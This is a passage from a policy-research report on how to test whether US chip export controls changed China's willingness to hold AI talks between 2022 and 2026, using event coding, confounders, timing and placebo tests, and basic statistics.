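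The Geneva meeting is hard to code. Some on the American side complained privately that the Chinese delegation leaned heavily towards diplomats and general policy officials, that it spent its time criticising US restrictions, and that the talks never seriously engaged with the most advanced AI. On that account, the meeting looks like a clear step 1. The Americans also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and a generous coder might assign step 3 because the meeting covered specific risks. Under the definition above, it would reach step 3 only if Chinese delegates gave a substantial answer, and the public record doesn't show whether they did.

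The complaint about diplomats is also weaker than it seems. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, while the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team. It judges that technical expertise was badly lacking at Geneva and that neither government had an institution that combined such expertise with real authority. A low score for Chinese experts may therefore reflect how both governments were organised and have little to do with enthusiasm.

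The Washington summit is the hardest to code. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China and the United States agreed to establish a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the arrangement a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected it to meet by November. Because each government announced the agreement separately and under a different name, a strict coder would not count it as a signed statement, but one who cares about substance would.

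The incident channel could be an obligation. But Triolo, the critic of tighter controls cited earlier, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. Without a threshold, neither government could show that the other had broken its word. In November Bessent was still saying that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, according to the paraphrase in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Washington is a step 1 on the strict reading and a step 5 on the generous one, so coders would agree on it less than on any other event, even though it matters most for judging the recent revival.

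Even the number of talks is open to argument. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held their "first dialogue" on AI during trade consultations in New York in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's report on the summit a few days later referred to the "next round" in November, which suggests that New York was the previous one. Counting New York as a round of official talks gives a gap of about 28 months since Geneva. Counting the May 2026 agreement to hold talks gives two years, and treating New York as a trade meeting with AI on the agenda gives a longer gap than either. Choosing a definition before looking at the dates of the controls prevents the choice from favouring an answer.

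Two people should code the events separately. Siddiqui and colleagues worked this way when they compared 44 American and Chinese documents on AI. Two of them independently judged how far the countries' positions overlapped, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate a formal measure of agreement, which would show a reader how much the coding depends on the coder. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

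kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two coders judge whether China discussed specific risks at ten meetings. Each answers yes six times, and they agree on eight meetings. By chance, they would both say yes 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both say no 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. If one coder changes a single yes to a no, so that they agree on nine meetings, kappa rises to 0.80. With a record this short, it's more useful to publish the disputed cases than to rely on kappa.

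Researchers could also measure willingness by looking at what Chinese institutions write for domestic readers. Siddiqui and colleagues left international declarations out of their 44 documents to focus on such writing. They found at least moderate overlap between Chinese and American documents on every major category of risk except privacy. Domestic documents have an advantage over meetings because they don't require a willing partner. But the team collected its documents in April 2024, and it would take several more such snapshots to see whether Chinese thinking changed after chip controls were tightened.

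### Indicators for the rival causes

A *rival cause* is anything other than chip controls that could explain a change in engagement. Each one needs an indicator that an analyst can date without first looking at what happened to the AI talks.

| Rival cause | Indicator | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Tariff rates; start and end of truces | Escalation, April 2025; first truce, May 2025; Busan truce, 30 October 2025; extension, September 2026 |
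| Taiwan | Size and date of US arms sales; visits by senior politicians | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi in Taipei, August 2022; arms package of about $11 billion, December 2025 |
| Leadership priorities | Treatment of AI risk in top Communist Party documents | Third Plenum, July 2024; Politburo study session, April 2025; Xi's speech, July 2026 |
| General relations | Monthly indices from newspapers or recorded events | Trade war of 2025; partial recovery from late 2025 |
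| AI advances | Major model releases; estimated US lead; serious incidents | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025; Anthropic's Mythos, spring 2026; attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 |
| US interest in talks | Offers to meet; AI on summit agendas | Cool from January 2025; Treasury puts AI on the summit agenda, April 2026 |

Tariffs look easy to measure because governments publish the rates. In April 2025 American and Chinese duties passed 100%, which NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) describes as high enough to prohibit trade. Trump and Xi then suspended some tariffs, export controls and port fees at Busan, in South Korea, according to JIIA's *脆弱な安定期における米中の共存と台湾情勢*. ShanghaiTech University's *中美元首会晤后 大国博弈进入“建设性战略稳定”新阶段* (2026) gives November 2026 as the end of that truce, but the two governments have since extended it to 10 January 2027.

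Tariff rates don't reflect threats, however, and a threatened tariff can sour a negotiation as much as a real one. A newspaper index might capture these threats. FRED's *Trade Policy Uncertainty Index*, which tracks discussion of the subject in mainland Chinese papers, stood at 686 in October 2025 and 757 in November, then fell to 324 by February 2026. The index rose in the month after the Busan truce. Newspapers presumably write about trade uncertainty when it is easing as well as when it is growing, so a single month's figure is hard to interpret. As of May 2026, the series ran only to April, so it did not yet cover the September and November summits.

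Taiwan's influence is harder to measure from arms sales and visits alone, although China has suspended other official talks over them. JIIA notes that Taiwan did not come up at Busan. By the time Trump and Xi spoke by telephone in November, remarks by Japan's prime minister about a Taiwan emergency had caused a row between Tokyo and Beijing, and Xi seems to have devoted much of the call to the island. Taiwan can therefore move up the agenda without a US arms sale or visit. An analyst could also track how prominent Taiwan is in Chinese accounts of leaders' meetings, but those accounts are partly diplomatic tools, so they are an imperfect measure of China's concern.

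To measure leadership priorities, it helps to distinguish passing mentions of AI risk from plans to address it. The Third Plenum, a meeting at which the party sets its economic and social programme, called for a system to supervise AI safety. It listed this alongside pandemics and cybersecurity but did not specify which AI risks it meant. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, went further in April 2025 at only its second collective study session on AI. The session's summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

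An analyst would score the Politburo's text higher, and should apply the same test to Xi's July 2026 speech. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a call for more of it may refer to censorship or espionage. Leaders can also care about AI risk and still prefer growth, so an index of safety language alone would miss the shift that Singer and colleagues describe. They say China's leadership pushed AI development with greater urgency after DeepSeek's R1 model showed in January 2025 that a Chinese company could compete near the frontier.

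Tracking AI advances requires two indicators, one for how capable the models are and one for the size of the American lead. Release dates can serve as the indicator of capability, though officials sometimes see a model before the public does. Estimates of the lead vary both in size and in what they measure. In 2026 the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind the best American ones, while Stanford's AI Index put the leading Chinese model 2.7% behind on performance, according to Geopolitechs. An analyst has to use the same measure throughout, because switching could make the lead appear to change when it hadn't.

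The indicator for American interest should be what Washington offered, and then what its officials said. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". On 24 April 2026 a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda of the Beijing summit. Asia Society noted that Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of that summit, but Washington issued no matching statement. In September China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The scale has no step for such praise because it is easy to give.

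### Measuring general relations

Several research groups have turned the state of US–China relations into a monthly number, and their methods matter a good deal here.

Researchers at Tsinghua University use recorded events to score China's relations with major powers from −9 to 9. Using a Chinese university's scores may be an advantage, because China's willingness to engage depends on how relations look from Beijing. An analyst should first check that the scores cover 2025 and 2026. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy also runs an annual opinion survey. In the 2025 edition, *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, respondents thought that the United States was trying to contain China but still supported trade with it. The survey measures public opinion, so it can't replace the bilateral scores.

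Rogers, Sun and Sun (2024), in *U.S.-China Tension*, instead built an index of how often newspaper articles about tension between the two countries appear, using machine learning to help choose the search terms (VoxChina, *US–China Tensions*). The index rose after the bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and during the trade disputes of 2018 and 2019, among other episodes Sun lists in *U.S.-China Tension*. It also moves with the two countries' disagreement at the United Nations and with the share of bills in Congress that the researchers classed as anti-China. These checks make it a believable measure of tension. Yenilmez and Kantar (2026), in *Is It Virtual or Real?*, have since examined whether its increases come from actual policies or from market speculation.

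The index may partly measure the chip controls themselves, because when BIS tightens them, newspapers write about US–China tension and the index rises. An analyst who holds the index constant then compares tightenings that made news with months without a tightening that were equally tense for other reasons, which is an odd comparison.

Indices built from events share some of that problem, but an analyst can remove particular events from them. Riskalab's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database* contains about 1.77 million interactions between 1979 and 2026, each scored from −10 (severe conflict) to 10 (close cooperation). An analyst could remove the entries about chips and recalculate the monthly average. A database from the French research centre CEPII draws on the same news source and sorts articles from 164 news agencies into seven categories, but it stops in July 2025, so it doesn't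 cover Busan or 2026.

Surveys of experts can provide a rough check. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying the Experts*, described 2025 as tumultuous, with some stabilisation after the trade agreements late in the year. An index that showed relations at their best in April 2025 would therefore need explaining. *The China Backlash* measures American attitudes instead. It finds that presidential documents had grown steadily more negative about China since the early 2000s, but a trend that slow can't explain why talks stopped and restarted within two years.

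### The causal diagram

A causal diagram is a set of factors joined by arrows, each of which runs from a cause to something it may affect. For chip controls and AI diplomacy, the main arrows are these:

- Tariffs and Taiwan → general relations.
- AI advances → chip controls, US interest in talks and Chinese leadership priorities.
- General relations before a rule → the rule's timing, and general relations afterwards.
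- Chip controls → general relations afterwards → Chinese willingness.
- Chip controls → Chinese willingness by other routes, such as the hope of bargaining for relief.
- Leadership priorities → Chinese willingness.
- US interest in talks → offers to meet.
- Offers and Chinese willingness together → engagement.

There is direct evidence that US-China relations affect the timing of chip controls. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to the company Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If he was right, good relations delayed tighter controls. Good relations also make talks easier, so they are a confounder when measuring how controls affect diplomacy.

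The evidence for the opposite direction is that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the remote-access rule. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Chinese trade expert He Weiwen warned that China and the United States had to manage such differences to keep relations from deteriorating further.

With arrows in both directions, the choice of what to hold constant can decide the answer. Suppose that we could score both relations and engagement in points, and that we knew the following:

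- a tightening worsens relations by 2 points;
- each point of relations is worth 0.5 points of engagement;
- a tightening lowers engagement by a further 0.5 points by other routes.

The full effect of a tightening is then (−2 × 0.5) − 0.5 = −1.5 points of engagement. Suppose also that Washington tends to tighten controls when relations are already 1 point worse than usual, and that this difference persists. Three analysts could get three different answers from the same record.

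One analyst compares tightenings with other periods and adjusts for nothing. Relations are 3 points worse after the tightenings, but the rule caused only 2 of those points, and the other predates it. She therefore finds (−3 × 0.5) − 0.5 = −2.0, which overstates the damage. Her colleague holds relations after the rule constant, which removes the damage the rule did through relations, so he finds only −0.5. A third analyst holds relations *before* the rule constant and gets the correct estimate, −1.5.

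In practice that means using an index value from before the announcement. A monthly figure for November 2026 would mix two weeks before the remote-access rule with two weeks after it, so October's figure is safer. If officials in Beijing had already heard that a rule was coming, even October's figure might reflect some of the damage.

Holding later relations constant can also introduce a new error. For example, a study might compare only tightenings after which relations stayed warm. Something must have kept them warm, possibly the rapport between Trump and Xi. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed at Shenzhen, three days after the remote-access rule, to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". If that rapport also made Xi readier to talk about AI, comparing Shenzhen with other warm periods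 would make the rule look harmless when rapport had only offset its harm.

### How often the causes coincide

These problems would matter less if the tightenings came when there were no major tariff or Taiwan events. We can test this by checking for such events in the 60 days before and after each of the seven tightenings since October 2022. An event counts as major if it is a change in tariffs on Chinese goods in general, a tariff truce or its extension, a US arms sale to Taiwan of at least $1 billion, or a visit by Taiwan's president to US soil or by the Speaker of the House to Taiwan.

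| Tightening | A major event within 60 days | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | US approves $1.1 billion in arms for Taiwan, 2 September 2022 | 35 days before |
| 17 October 2023 | None | – |
| 2 December 2024 | Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, stops in Hawaii, 30 November 2024 | 2 days before |
| 13 January 2025 | Trump orders a 10% tariff on Chinese goods, 1 February 2025 | 19 days after |
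| April 2025 | Tariff escalation | Same month |
| 29 September 2025 | Busan truce, 30 October 2025 | 31 days after |
| 16 November 2026 | Tariff truce extended, 24 September 2026 | 53 days before |

Six of the seven tightenings overlap with a major event, four involving tariffs and two involving Taiwan. If engagement changed after one of those six, an analyst would have to separate at least two possible explanations.

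The overlaps don't show that Washington coordinated its chip rules with its tariffs, because tariff news came so often in 2025 that overlap was unavoidable. Major changes or truces came on 1 February, 9 April, 12 May, 11 August and 30 October, so every day of that year up to 29 December was within 60 days of one. Any three dates BIS chose in that period would have produced the same result.

Events before a tightening also raise a different problem from those after it. The arms sale of September 2022 is a possible confounder because it may have influenced both Washington's mood when it wrote the first controls and China's readiness to talk. The Busan truce was partly a consequence of a rule issued a month earlier, since suspending that rule was part of the bargain. Subtracting the effect of the truce would therefore subtract some of the effect of the controls.

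The count depends on the definitions. A 30-day window would exclude the listed events for October 2022, September 2025 and November 2026. The October 2023 tightening has no overlapping event only because the $1 billion threshold excludes a $500 million sale to Taiwan, which Washington had approved 55 days earlier. A threshold low enough to include that sale would raise the overlap to seven out of seven.

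## Testing the timing of controls and talks

A *timing test* compares Chinese engagement shortly before and shortly after a dated change in the chip controls. If China had been joining talks regularly and stopped within weeks of a tightening, the tightening would be an obvious possible cause. But tariff and Taiwan events often fall in the same weeks, so the test can't show by itself that the controls were responsible. It can also mislead because the result may depend on which date the analyst assigns to a rule, or on how many weeks she counts.

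### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Fix the date of the change in controls. This could be the day news of it leaked, the day the government announced it or the day it took effect.
2. Choose how many days to count on either side of that date, before looking at what happened in them.
3. Compare engagement in the two windows.
4. Repeat the comparison on *placebo dates*, when the controls did not change, to see how often engagement shifts anyway.
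5. Check whether the governments had already scheduled the diplomatic event when the change came.

The October 2023 tightening shows how much the choice of date matters. BIS released the rule on 17 October, and the main chip rule took effect on 17 November. Of the ten diplomatic occasions from Xi's governance initiative in October 2023 to the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, only three fell within 60 days of either date, and all three (Xi's initiative, Bletchley and Woodside) fell between the two. The rule therefore appears to have set off a burst of diplomacy when counting from its release, but to have ended one when counting from the day it took effect.

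The right date depends on the explanation being tested. The announcement date suits explanations based on resentment or bargaining, but a shortage of computing power begins only when companies lose access to chips. Even when a rule takes effect, less may change in practice than the rule suggests. BIS agreed in January 2026 to consider sales of the H200, but in November Bessent saw "a paucity of orders" from China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Engagement after that loosening is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would behave if Chinese companies were buying better American chips in bulk.

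The length of the window matters for similar reasons. A week is long enough to catch a cancelled meeting but not a decision to send more junior people next time. A year would include almost everything else that happened between the two countries. Even with a window between those lengths, the count can depend on which date the analyst gives a control. Nvidia disclosed on 15 April 2025 that the US government had told it by letter about the H20 restriction on 9 April. The Paris summit, where China signed the closing statement, had ended on 11 February, 57 days before the letter and 63 days before the disclosure. With a 60-day window, Paris counts as engagement before the tightening if the analyst dates the restriction from the private letter, but not if she dates it from the public disclosure.

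### Real dates and placebo dates

Here is the comparison for all seven tightenings, using the day of announcement and 60 days on either side.

| Tightening | Occasions before | Occasions after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| 17 October 2023 | 0 | 3 | Rise |
| 2 December 2024 | 1 (Lima) | 0 | Fall |
| 13 January 2025 | 1 (Lima) | 1 (Paris) | No change |
| April 2025 | 1 or 0 (Paris) | 0 | Fall or no change |
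| 29 September 2025 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| 16 November 2026 | 1 (Washington) | 1 so far (Shenzhen) | No change so far |

Engagement fell after one tightening, or two if April 2025 counts. To find out whether that is a lot, we can run the same comparison on the first day of each month from January 2023 to September 2026, excluding dates within 60 days of a tightening or loosening. Engagement fell after 5 of the 24 remaining placebo dates, rose after 7 and did not change after 12.

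Engagement falls about 21% of the time when the controls haven't changed. At that rate, we would expect about 1.5 falls after seven tightenings (7 × 5/24), and the actual number is one or two. On this measure, engagement seems about as likely to fall after a tightening as at any other time.

This is weak support for the view that controls make little difference, because the measure is coarse. It counts a three-day summit and a single speech as one occasion each. For October 2022 and September 2025, neither window contained any occasions, so "no change" only means that China had no talks to abandon. The placebo dates also overlap. Both June and July 2024 show a fall because the Geneva meeting was in May, and the five falls come from only three clusters of diplomacy. Counting the September 2026 talks in New York separately from the Washington summit would also put two occasions before the November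 2026 rule, which would then show a fall until another occasion took place.

Scheduling is an even bigger problem, because most of the ten occasions took place at or alongside a summit or conference whose date governments had fixed long before. Those in Woodside, Lima and Shenzhen all accompanied annual meetings of APEC, a forum of Asian and Pacific economies. The dates of such meetings are not evidence of how Beijing felt that month. But China could still decide at short notice whether to cancel, whom to send and what to agree to, so a reaction would show in those decisions.

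### October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative a day after BIS released its rule, too soon for Chinese officials to have written the initiative in response. They had even less time than the dates suggest, because Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington at that time of year, and anything released during the American working day reaches Beijing in the evening or overnight.

Officials could still have added a sentence at the last minute. The initiative objects to barriers and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, but China had already been under chip controls for a year and could have made that complaint without a new rule. Comparing the text with a draft from before 17 October would show whether anyone changed it, but no such draft is public.

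A longer gap would not have been proof either. If Xi had spoken three weeks after the rule, his officials would have had time to react, but also to finish something they had been working on since the summer. To show a reaction, an analyst needs a sign that the rule changed China's plans, such as a cancelled session or an official who gives the rule as the reason for a change.

Bletchley and Woodside are more informative than the initiative, even though both were scheduled before the rule came out. China could have stayed away from Bletchley or refused to sign the declaration there. Xi could have met Biden at Woodside without agreeing to government talks on AI. He agreed to the talks 29 days after a major tightening of chip controls, so the tightening did not cause an immediate break in AI diplomacy.

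The October rule may have done damage that took too long to appear within a 60-day window. The Geneva talks took place six months after the Woodside summit. If resentment of the rule made the Chinese delegation in Geneva more interested in complaining about US restrictions than in discussing AI risk, the harm occurred in May 2024, after many other events that could also have affected the talks.

### Late 2024

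The sequence at the end of 2024 looks more like what critics of the controls would expect. Biden and Xi reached their agreement on nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November, and BIS tightened the controls on 2 December. The two countries then held no official talks on AI risk for well over a year.

But Trump had won the presidential election eleven days before Lima, and when BIS issued the December rule, Biden had 49 days left in office. Beijing had little reason to open a new round of talks with officials who were about to leave, and the officials who replaced them showed little interest in the subject. Both would have been true without the December rule. BIS also tightened controls again within the 60-day window after that rule, with the AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January, so even a clear fall in engagement could not be attributed to either rule alone.

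The December rule came after the Lima agreement, so it can't have caused the agreement unless Beijing knew the rule was coming and hoped to soften it. Washington may also have held the rule back until the Lima meeting was over. In that case the agreement would have affected the rule's date, and an analyst who read the sequence only as a rule damaging diplomacy would have missed that effect.

China answered the December controls quickly by banning exports of certain minerals to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Its silence on AI talks was therefore not a sign of indifference to the controls, since no AI meeting was scheduled for it to cancel.

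The result for December 2024 also depends on the length of the window. China signed the Paris statement on AI 71 days after the rule, so 75-day windows contain one occasion before the rule and one after, and the count does not fall. An analyst interested only in talks with Washington should leave Paris out, since the United States did not sign, but should decide this before seeing how it affects the result.

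### The warning before the September 2026 talks

In the summer of 2026, US officials accused Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, of training its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and Bessent warned of sanctions. BIS was also investigating whether companies like Moonshot were using advanced American chips illegally. Triolo warned that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both the AI dialogue planned for September and the meeting between Trump and Xi, according to a Reuters report that CTV News carried.

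China announced measures against US curbs in early August, as China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reported. Bessent and He Lifeng still met for talks in New York on 20 September, and Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Trump received Xi at the White House four days later.

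It would be unfair to count this as a failed prediction, because Triolo had said the danger depended on how many Chinese companies Washington targeted and how severely. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry protested against US sanctions on Chinese AI companies on 21 October. If Washington imposed those sanctions shortly before the protest, the condition in Triolo's warning had not been met when the talks took place in September. American officials may have delayed the sanctions because they wanted the talks to succeed.

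The episode shows that threats of sanctions, an investigation into chip smuggling and some Chinese countermeasures were not enough to stop a meeting that both governments wanted. The October sanctions did not keep China away from Shenzhen in November either.

### November 2026

Diplomacy influenced the date of the remote-access rule, which otherwise looks like the cleanest case because BIS issued it on 16 November, three days before the two presidents met. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that Bessent pushed for the rule for months, while Trump's courtship of Xi and a group of sceptical advisers slowed it down. Bessent got his way only hours before leaving for Asia. On the day of the release, Trump was still telling reporters that there were two views within his administration, one of which was that "you don't want to insult China".

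A scandal seems to have broken the deadlock. Earlier that month, Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia after revelations of an affair with a woman whom the United States suspects of spying for China. According to The Straits Times, the scandal and the Republican defeat in the midterm elections both strengthened the officials who wanted tougher controls. A timing test works best with events whose dates are unrelated to China's interest in AI talks, and neither the affair nor the elections had much to do with that interest. But the scandal is less useful for the test because a suspected Chinese spying operation can damage relations by itself.

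The Shenzhen meeting was scheduled well before the rule. APEC had set its own dates, and Berkowitz reported that the White House had announced in September that the AI dialogue would meet by November. By 11 November Bessent was describing what the dialogue would do. So Trump and Xi were not responding to the rule when they met and discussed AI. China had three days to cancel the meeting or take AI off the agenda, and it did neither.

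China's foreign ministry protested on 17 November, calling the rule "typical economic coercion" that went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way", but also asked it to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In these reports, neither ministry threatened the AI talks.

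The two governments gave different accounts of Shenzhen. In China's readout, or published summary of the meeting, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua. The readout contained nothing about chips or military uses of AI. In the longer Chinese-language readout, Trump proposed more cooperation on agriculture, energy and "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. Xi asked both sides to manage constructively the differences they could not yet resolve, which The Straits Times took as a veiled reference to the chip rule.

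Bessent was more specific, describing an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included it. Trump announced his "joint guardrails" on 20 November, a change from his earlier insistence that regulation would help China win the AI race, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

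Xi's language had changed much less. At the White House on 24 September, he had already urged that AI stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He repeated the idea eight weeks later, three days after the rule. Any visible change in public position between the two summits was Trump's, so an analyst who scored the joint outcome without separating the two sides might wrongly credit the rule with making China more cooperative.

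### After Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue formally met in Shenzhen. Bessent had planned to meet He Lifeng there to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a channel for AI emergencies. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent later said Huang had not come up in his conversation with the Chinese, so some conversation took place. But the accounts of the summit don't mention any AI delegations, agenda or date for a next round. An analyst should record a meeting between the presidents that covered AI and leave the entry for the dialogue blank.

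By early December, China had not announced any measure as its response to the rule. On 24 November it extended the pause in its mineral export controls. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was "having some patience" with Washington and could still act later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce, with a "re-escalation switch" to use if the next chip rule went further. On 4 December the foreign ministry protested again, warning against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

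In October, China released new controls on equipment related to drones, tunnelling machines and dredgers, along with a proposal to ban or restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The controls took effect on 18 November, two days after the American rule and one day after the commerce ministry's threat. An analyst who looks only at the effective date could easily mistake them for retaliation, an error as misleading as using the wrong date for the American rule.

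China will also require licences for exports of large humanoid robots from 29 December. The Bulgarian news site Actualno described this as Beijing's response to the American chip restrictions. In the official notice, Beijing gave national security as the reason. The US Federal Communications Commission had announced limits on imported humanoid robots in late July. If the licences are retaliation at all, those limits seem at least as likely a trigger as a rule about data centres.

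### How much a run of falls would prove

Suppose that the record were tidier, and that engagement had fallen after every tightening. Would that show that the controls were responsible?

If chance alone made a fall as likely as a rise, the probability of a fall after every one of *n* tightenings would be (1/2)ⁿ. That is 1/16, or 6.25%, for four tightenings and 1/32, or about 3.1%, for five. Researchers often require a probability below 5% before they treat a pattern as more than luck, so four tightenings could not pass that test even if a fall followed every one.

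Five results in the same direction are not enough to reach the 5% significance level. Some analysts expect controls to reduce engagement and others expect them to increase it, so the test has to count five rises as well as five falls. If rises and falls are equally likely, the chance that all five results go the same way is 2/32, or 6.25%. With six results, it falls to about 3.1%.

The calculation also assumes that every tightening produces a rise or a fall, but at most three of the seven show any change, with one rise and two falls. Three coin tosses give two or more heads half the time, so we can learn nothing from this pattern.

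The result also depends on how often falls happen on ordinary dates. The placebo dates put the chance of a fall at 5/24 instead of 1/2. At 5/24, four falls out of four would happen about once in 530 tries, which would be hard to dismiss as luck. At 1/2, they would happen about once in 16 tries, which is unremarkable. An analyst therefore needs the placebo dates to interpret the result.

All these figures are calculated as if the tightenings were independent, which they aren't. The rules of December 2024 and January 2025 came 42 days apart, under the same outgoing president, and their windows overlap. A fall with a single cause could coincide with both. The seven tightenings may therefore provide only four or five independent pieces of evidence.

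Trying several windows raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tested windows of 30, 60 and 90 days and reported whichever gave four falls out of four, that chance could be as high as 1 − (15/16)³, or about 18%. It would be lower in practice because the windows share many of the same events, but it would still exceed the 6.25% for a single window. The analyst therefore has to choose the window before looking at the diplomatic record.

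A small record can also hide a real effect. Suppose that tightening the controls raised the chance of a fall from 50% to 75%. The probability of a fall after all four tightenings would then be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. A researcher would see a mixed record about two times out of three, even though the controls were doing substantial harm.

### When the order of events misleads

Even with a bigger record, comparing meetings before and after a rule could miss its effect, because Beijing may react before the rule exists. It had been bracing for tougher curbs since Huang's downfall, according to The Straits Times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese experts normally attend four meetings with Americans every two months. They hear that a rule is coming and attend only two in the two months before it, then two in the two months after. The comparison shows no change, although the rule reduced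 attendance by two meetings in each period.

Anticipation can also make a rule look more harmful than it was. Suppose Beijing usually attends four meetings, attends six in the hope of preventing a rule, and returns to four when the rule is issued. Engagement falls by two, but only to the level it would have been at if nobody had proposed the rule. Moving the event date back to the first leak helps in both cases, if the analyst can find out when the leak was. However, officials in Beijing may have known about the rule before newspapers reported it.

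A control's effects can also come after the test window has closed. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, but companies already renting out computing power above its threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Their deadline is 17 February 2027. Comments on the rule are due by 18 January, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), so BIS could still revise it. A 60-day window that began on 16 November closes on 15 January, before either date.

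The delayed effect could be large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times. Zhou said that China's response would depend on how much the American measures hurt Chinese companies. If he is right, Beijing can't yet know how it will react, and a calm December would be weak evidence that 2027 will be calm too. A longer window would capture the reaction, but it would also include the end of the trade truce on 10 January, a new Congress and possibly new tariffs.

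Summits can hide the effect of any rule. Five of the ten diplomatic occasions were meetings between the two presidents. Officials prepare for such meetings by finding agreements to announce and postponing quarrels, so AI cooperation tends to appear at summits whatever the state of the chip controls. Xi also had domestic reasons to want calm in late 2026, because a party leadership congress was due in 2027. Comparing two summits, such as those in September and November 2026, is fairer than comparing a week with a summit to a week without one.

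Governments also choose when to tighten controls. Four of the seven tightenings came in the 40 days before a meeting between the two presidents. Two of these were the rules that preceded the Woodside and Shenzhen meetings. The other two were the first controls, which came 38 days before Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, and the Affiliates Rule, which came 31 days before Busan. The timing may not have been deliberate, because the main international summits fall in the autumn and BIS has often issued its big rules then. But the months of delay in 2026 show that diplomacy can postpone a rule.

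That delay could make the controls look less harmful to the talks than they are. If Washington tightens controls only when it thinks the talks can survive, they will usually survive, and we could learn little from the record about what the same rule would do when the talks are fragile. Similarly, a doctor who gives a harsh drug only to her fittest patients will see few of them get worse, and she may conclude that the drug is harmless.

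### What it means when the talks continue

After chip controls were tightened in October 2023 and again in November 2026, China attended its scheduled meetings within a month and agreed to do more on AI. This is good evidence that neither tightening led to an immediate break in talks. Anyone who claims that tighter controls make China leave talks has to explain these two cases.

Even if China keeps attending meetings, the controls may have made it less cooperative. It could send people with less authority, answer fewer questions about its own models, or refuse a commitment it would otherwise have made. These changes would not show up in a count of meetings, and they might not show up in a readout either, since both governments like to describe their meetings as constructive.

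In Lima, the two presidents put their understanding on nuclear weapons on record. The November understanding on military AI, reached in Shenzhen, covers more ground, but the evidence for it is what Bessent told a television channel. The dates fit several explanations for this difference. China may have been less willing to put its name to something three days after a new chip rule. The negotiators may have run out of time. Or the Americans may have preferred to keep the agreement vague, since Trump had just declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the APEC summit, as VOA reported.

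The incident channel from the September summit will be easier to judge, because agreeing on a threshold for alerts requires each government to reveal something about its own companies. If the two governments were close to a threshold in October and Chinese negotiators then withdrew a proposal or stopped answering questions, the rule would have damaged the talks even though the meetings continued. To detect this, a researcher would need an account from someone who attended the talks, or a draft from before 16 November to compare with a later one.

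## Comparing AI talks with other issues and other partners

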